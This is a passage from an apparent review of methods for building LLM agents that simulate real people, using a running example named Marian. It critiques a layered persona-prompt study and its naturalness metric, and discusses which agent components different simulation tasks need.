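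Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, try to keep a character stable with one structured prompt. An outer layer sets how the character talks, a middle layer holds beliefs that emerge only under certain conditions, and an inner layer holds motives that the agent must never state. Marian's short texts would go in the outer layer. Her guilt about the gate might go in the middle layer, to emerge when her sister draws it out. The prompt also has rules for moving between stages of a conversation and for staying in character.

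They tested two characters, both teenage girls for training clinicians and parents, in one conversation of 49 turns and 16 averaging 13 turns. When a user switched from Hebrew to English, the character hesitated and carried on in English. Dror and colleagues also scored how natural the conversations were:

naturalness = e^(−0.089 × d²)

Here d is the distance from typical human conversations in repetitiveness, response to new topics and emotional language, adjusted for how much human conversations vary. The two characters scored 0.92 and 0.85, while five collections of conversations with other chatbots scored between 0.53 and 0.79.

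This is weak evidence for the design. The new characters ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while some of the older conversations came from ChatGPT-3.5. By the same measure, 504 of 528 ordinary chatbot conversations also counted as indistinguishable from human ones, so the measure is easy to pass. The characters' own developers played the clinician and the parent, and there was no comparison with a plain prompt or with any layer removed. Even a 49-turn conversation covers very little of a person's life.

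Tests for staying in character also need to change when the character is a real person. Dror and colleagues propose that a character should deny a false shared memory, such as a drink at the pub that never happened. But Marian might well say "oh yes" to be polite, and then her agent should too. An agent can also be too consistent from day to day, as well as too changeable. In the office study, all six versions of the agents had more uniform days than the real workers, on average across the five people.

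### Which tasks need all four parts

For answering a questionnaire, the evidence favours a good profile and a single model call, as long as the person's record fits in the prompt. Current models do much of the reasoning without extra steps, which have shown little benefit in simulations of real people. A single reply to Marian's sister needs slightly more, because the agent must know about the gate and write like Marian. The agent needs to search her messages only if they are too long to fit in the prompt. Neither task seems to need a separate planning step, though nobody has tested this properly for messages.

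Shopping sessions fall in between. The agent needs a record of what has happened so far and a set of actions that covers what the person might want to do. It is unknown whether the agent also needs an explicit plan.

An agent that stands in for Marian throughout March probably needs all four parts. It has to take in news, remember on Saturday a promise made on Tuesday, and change its afternoon plans when a visit is cancelled. This conclusion comes from the demands of the task rather than from experiments, since the village test measured believability and the office study tested only five people. A builder should therefore start with one prompt containing everything known about Marian, add one part at a time, and keep each part only if it helps the agent predict more of what she does.
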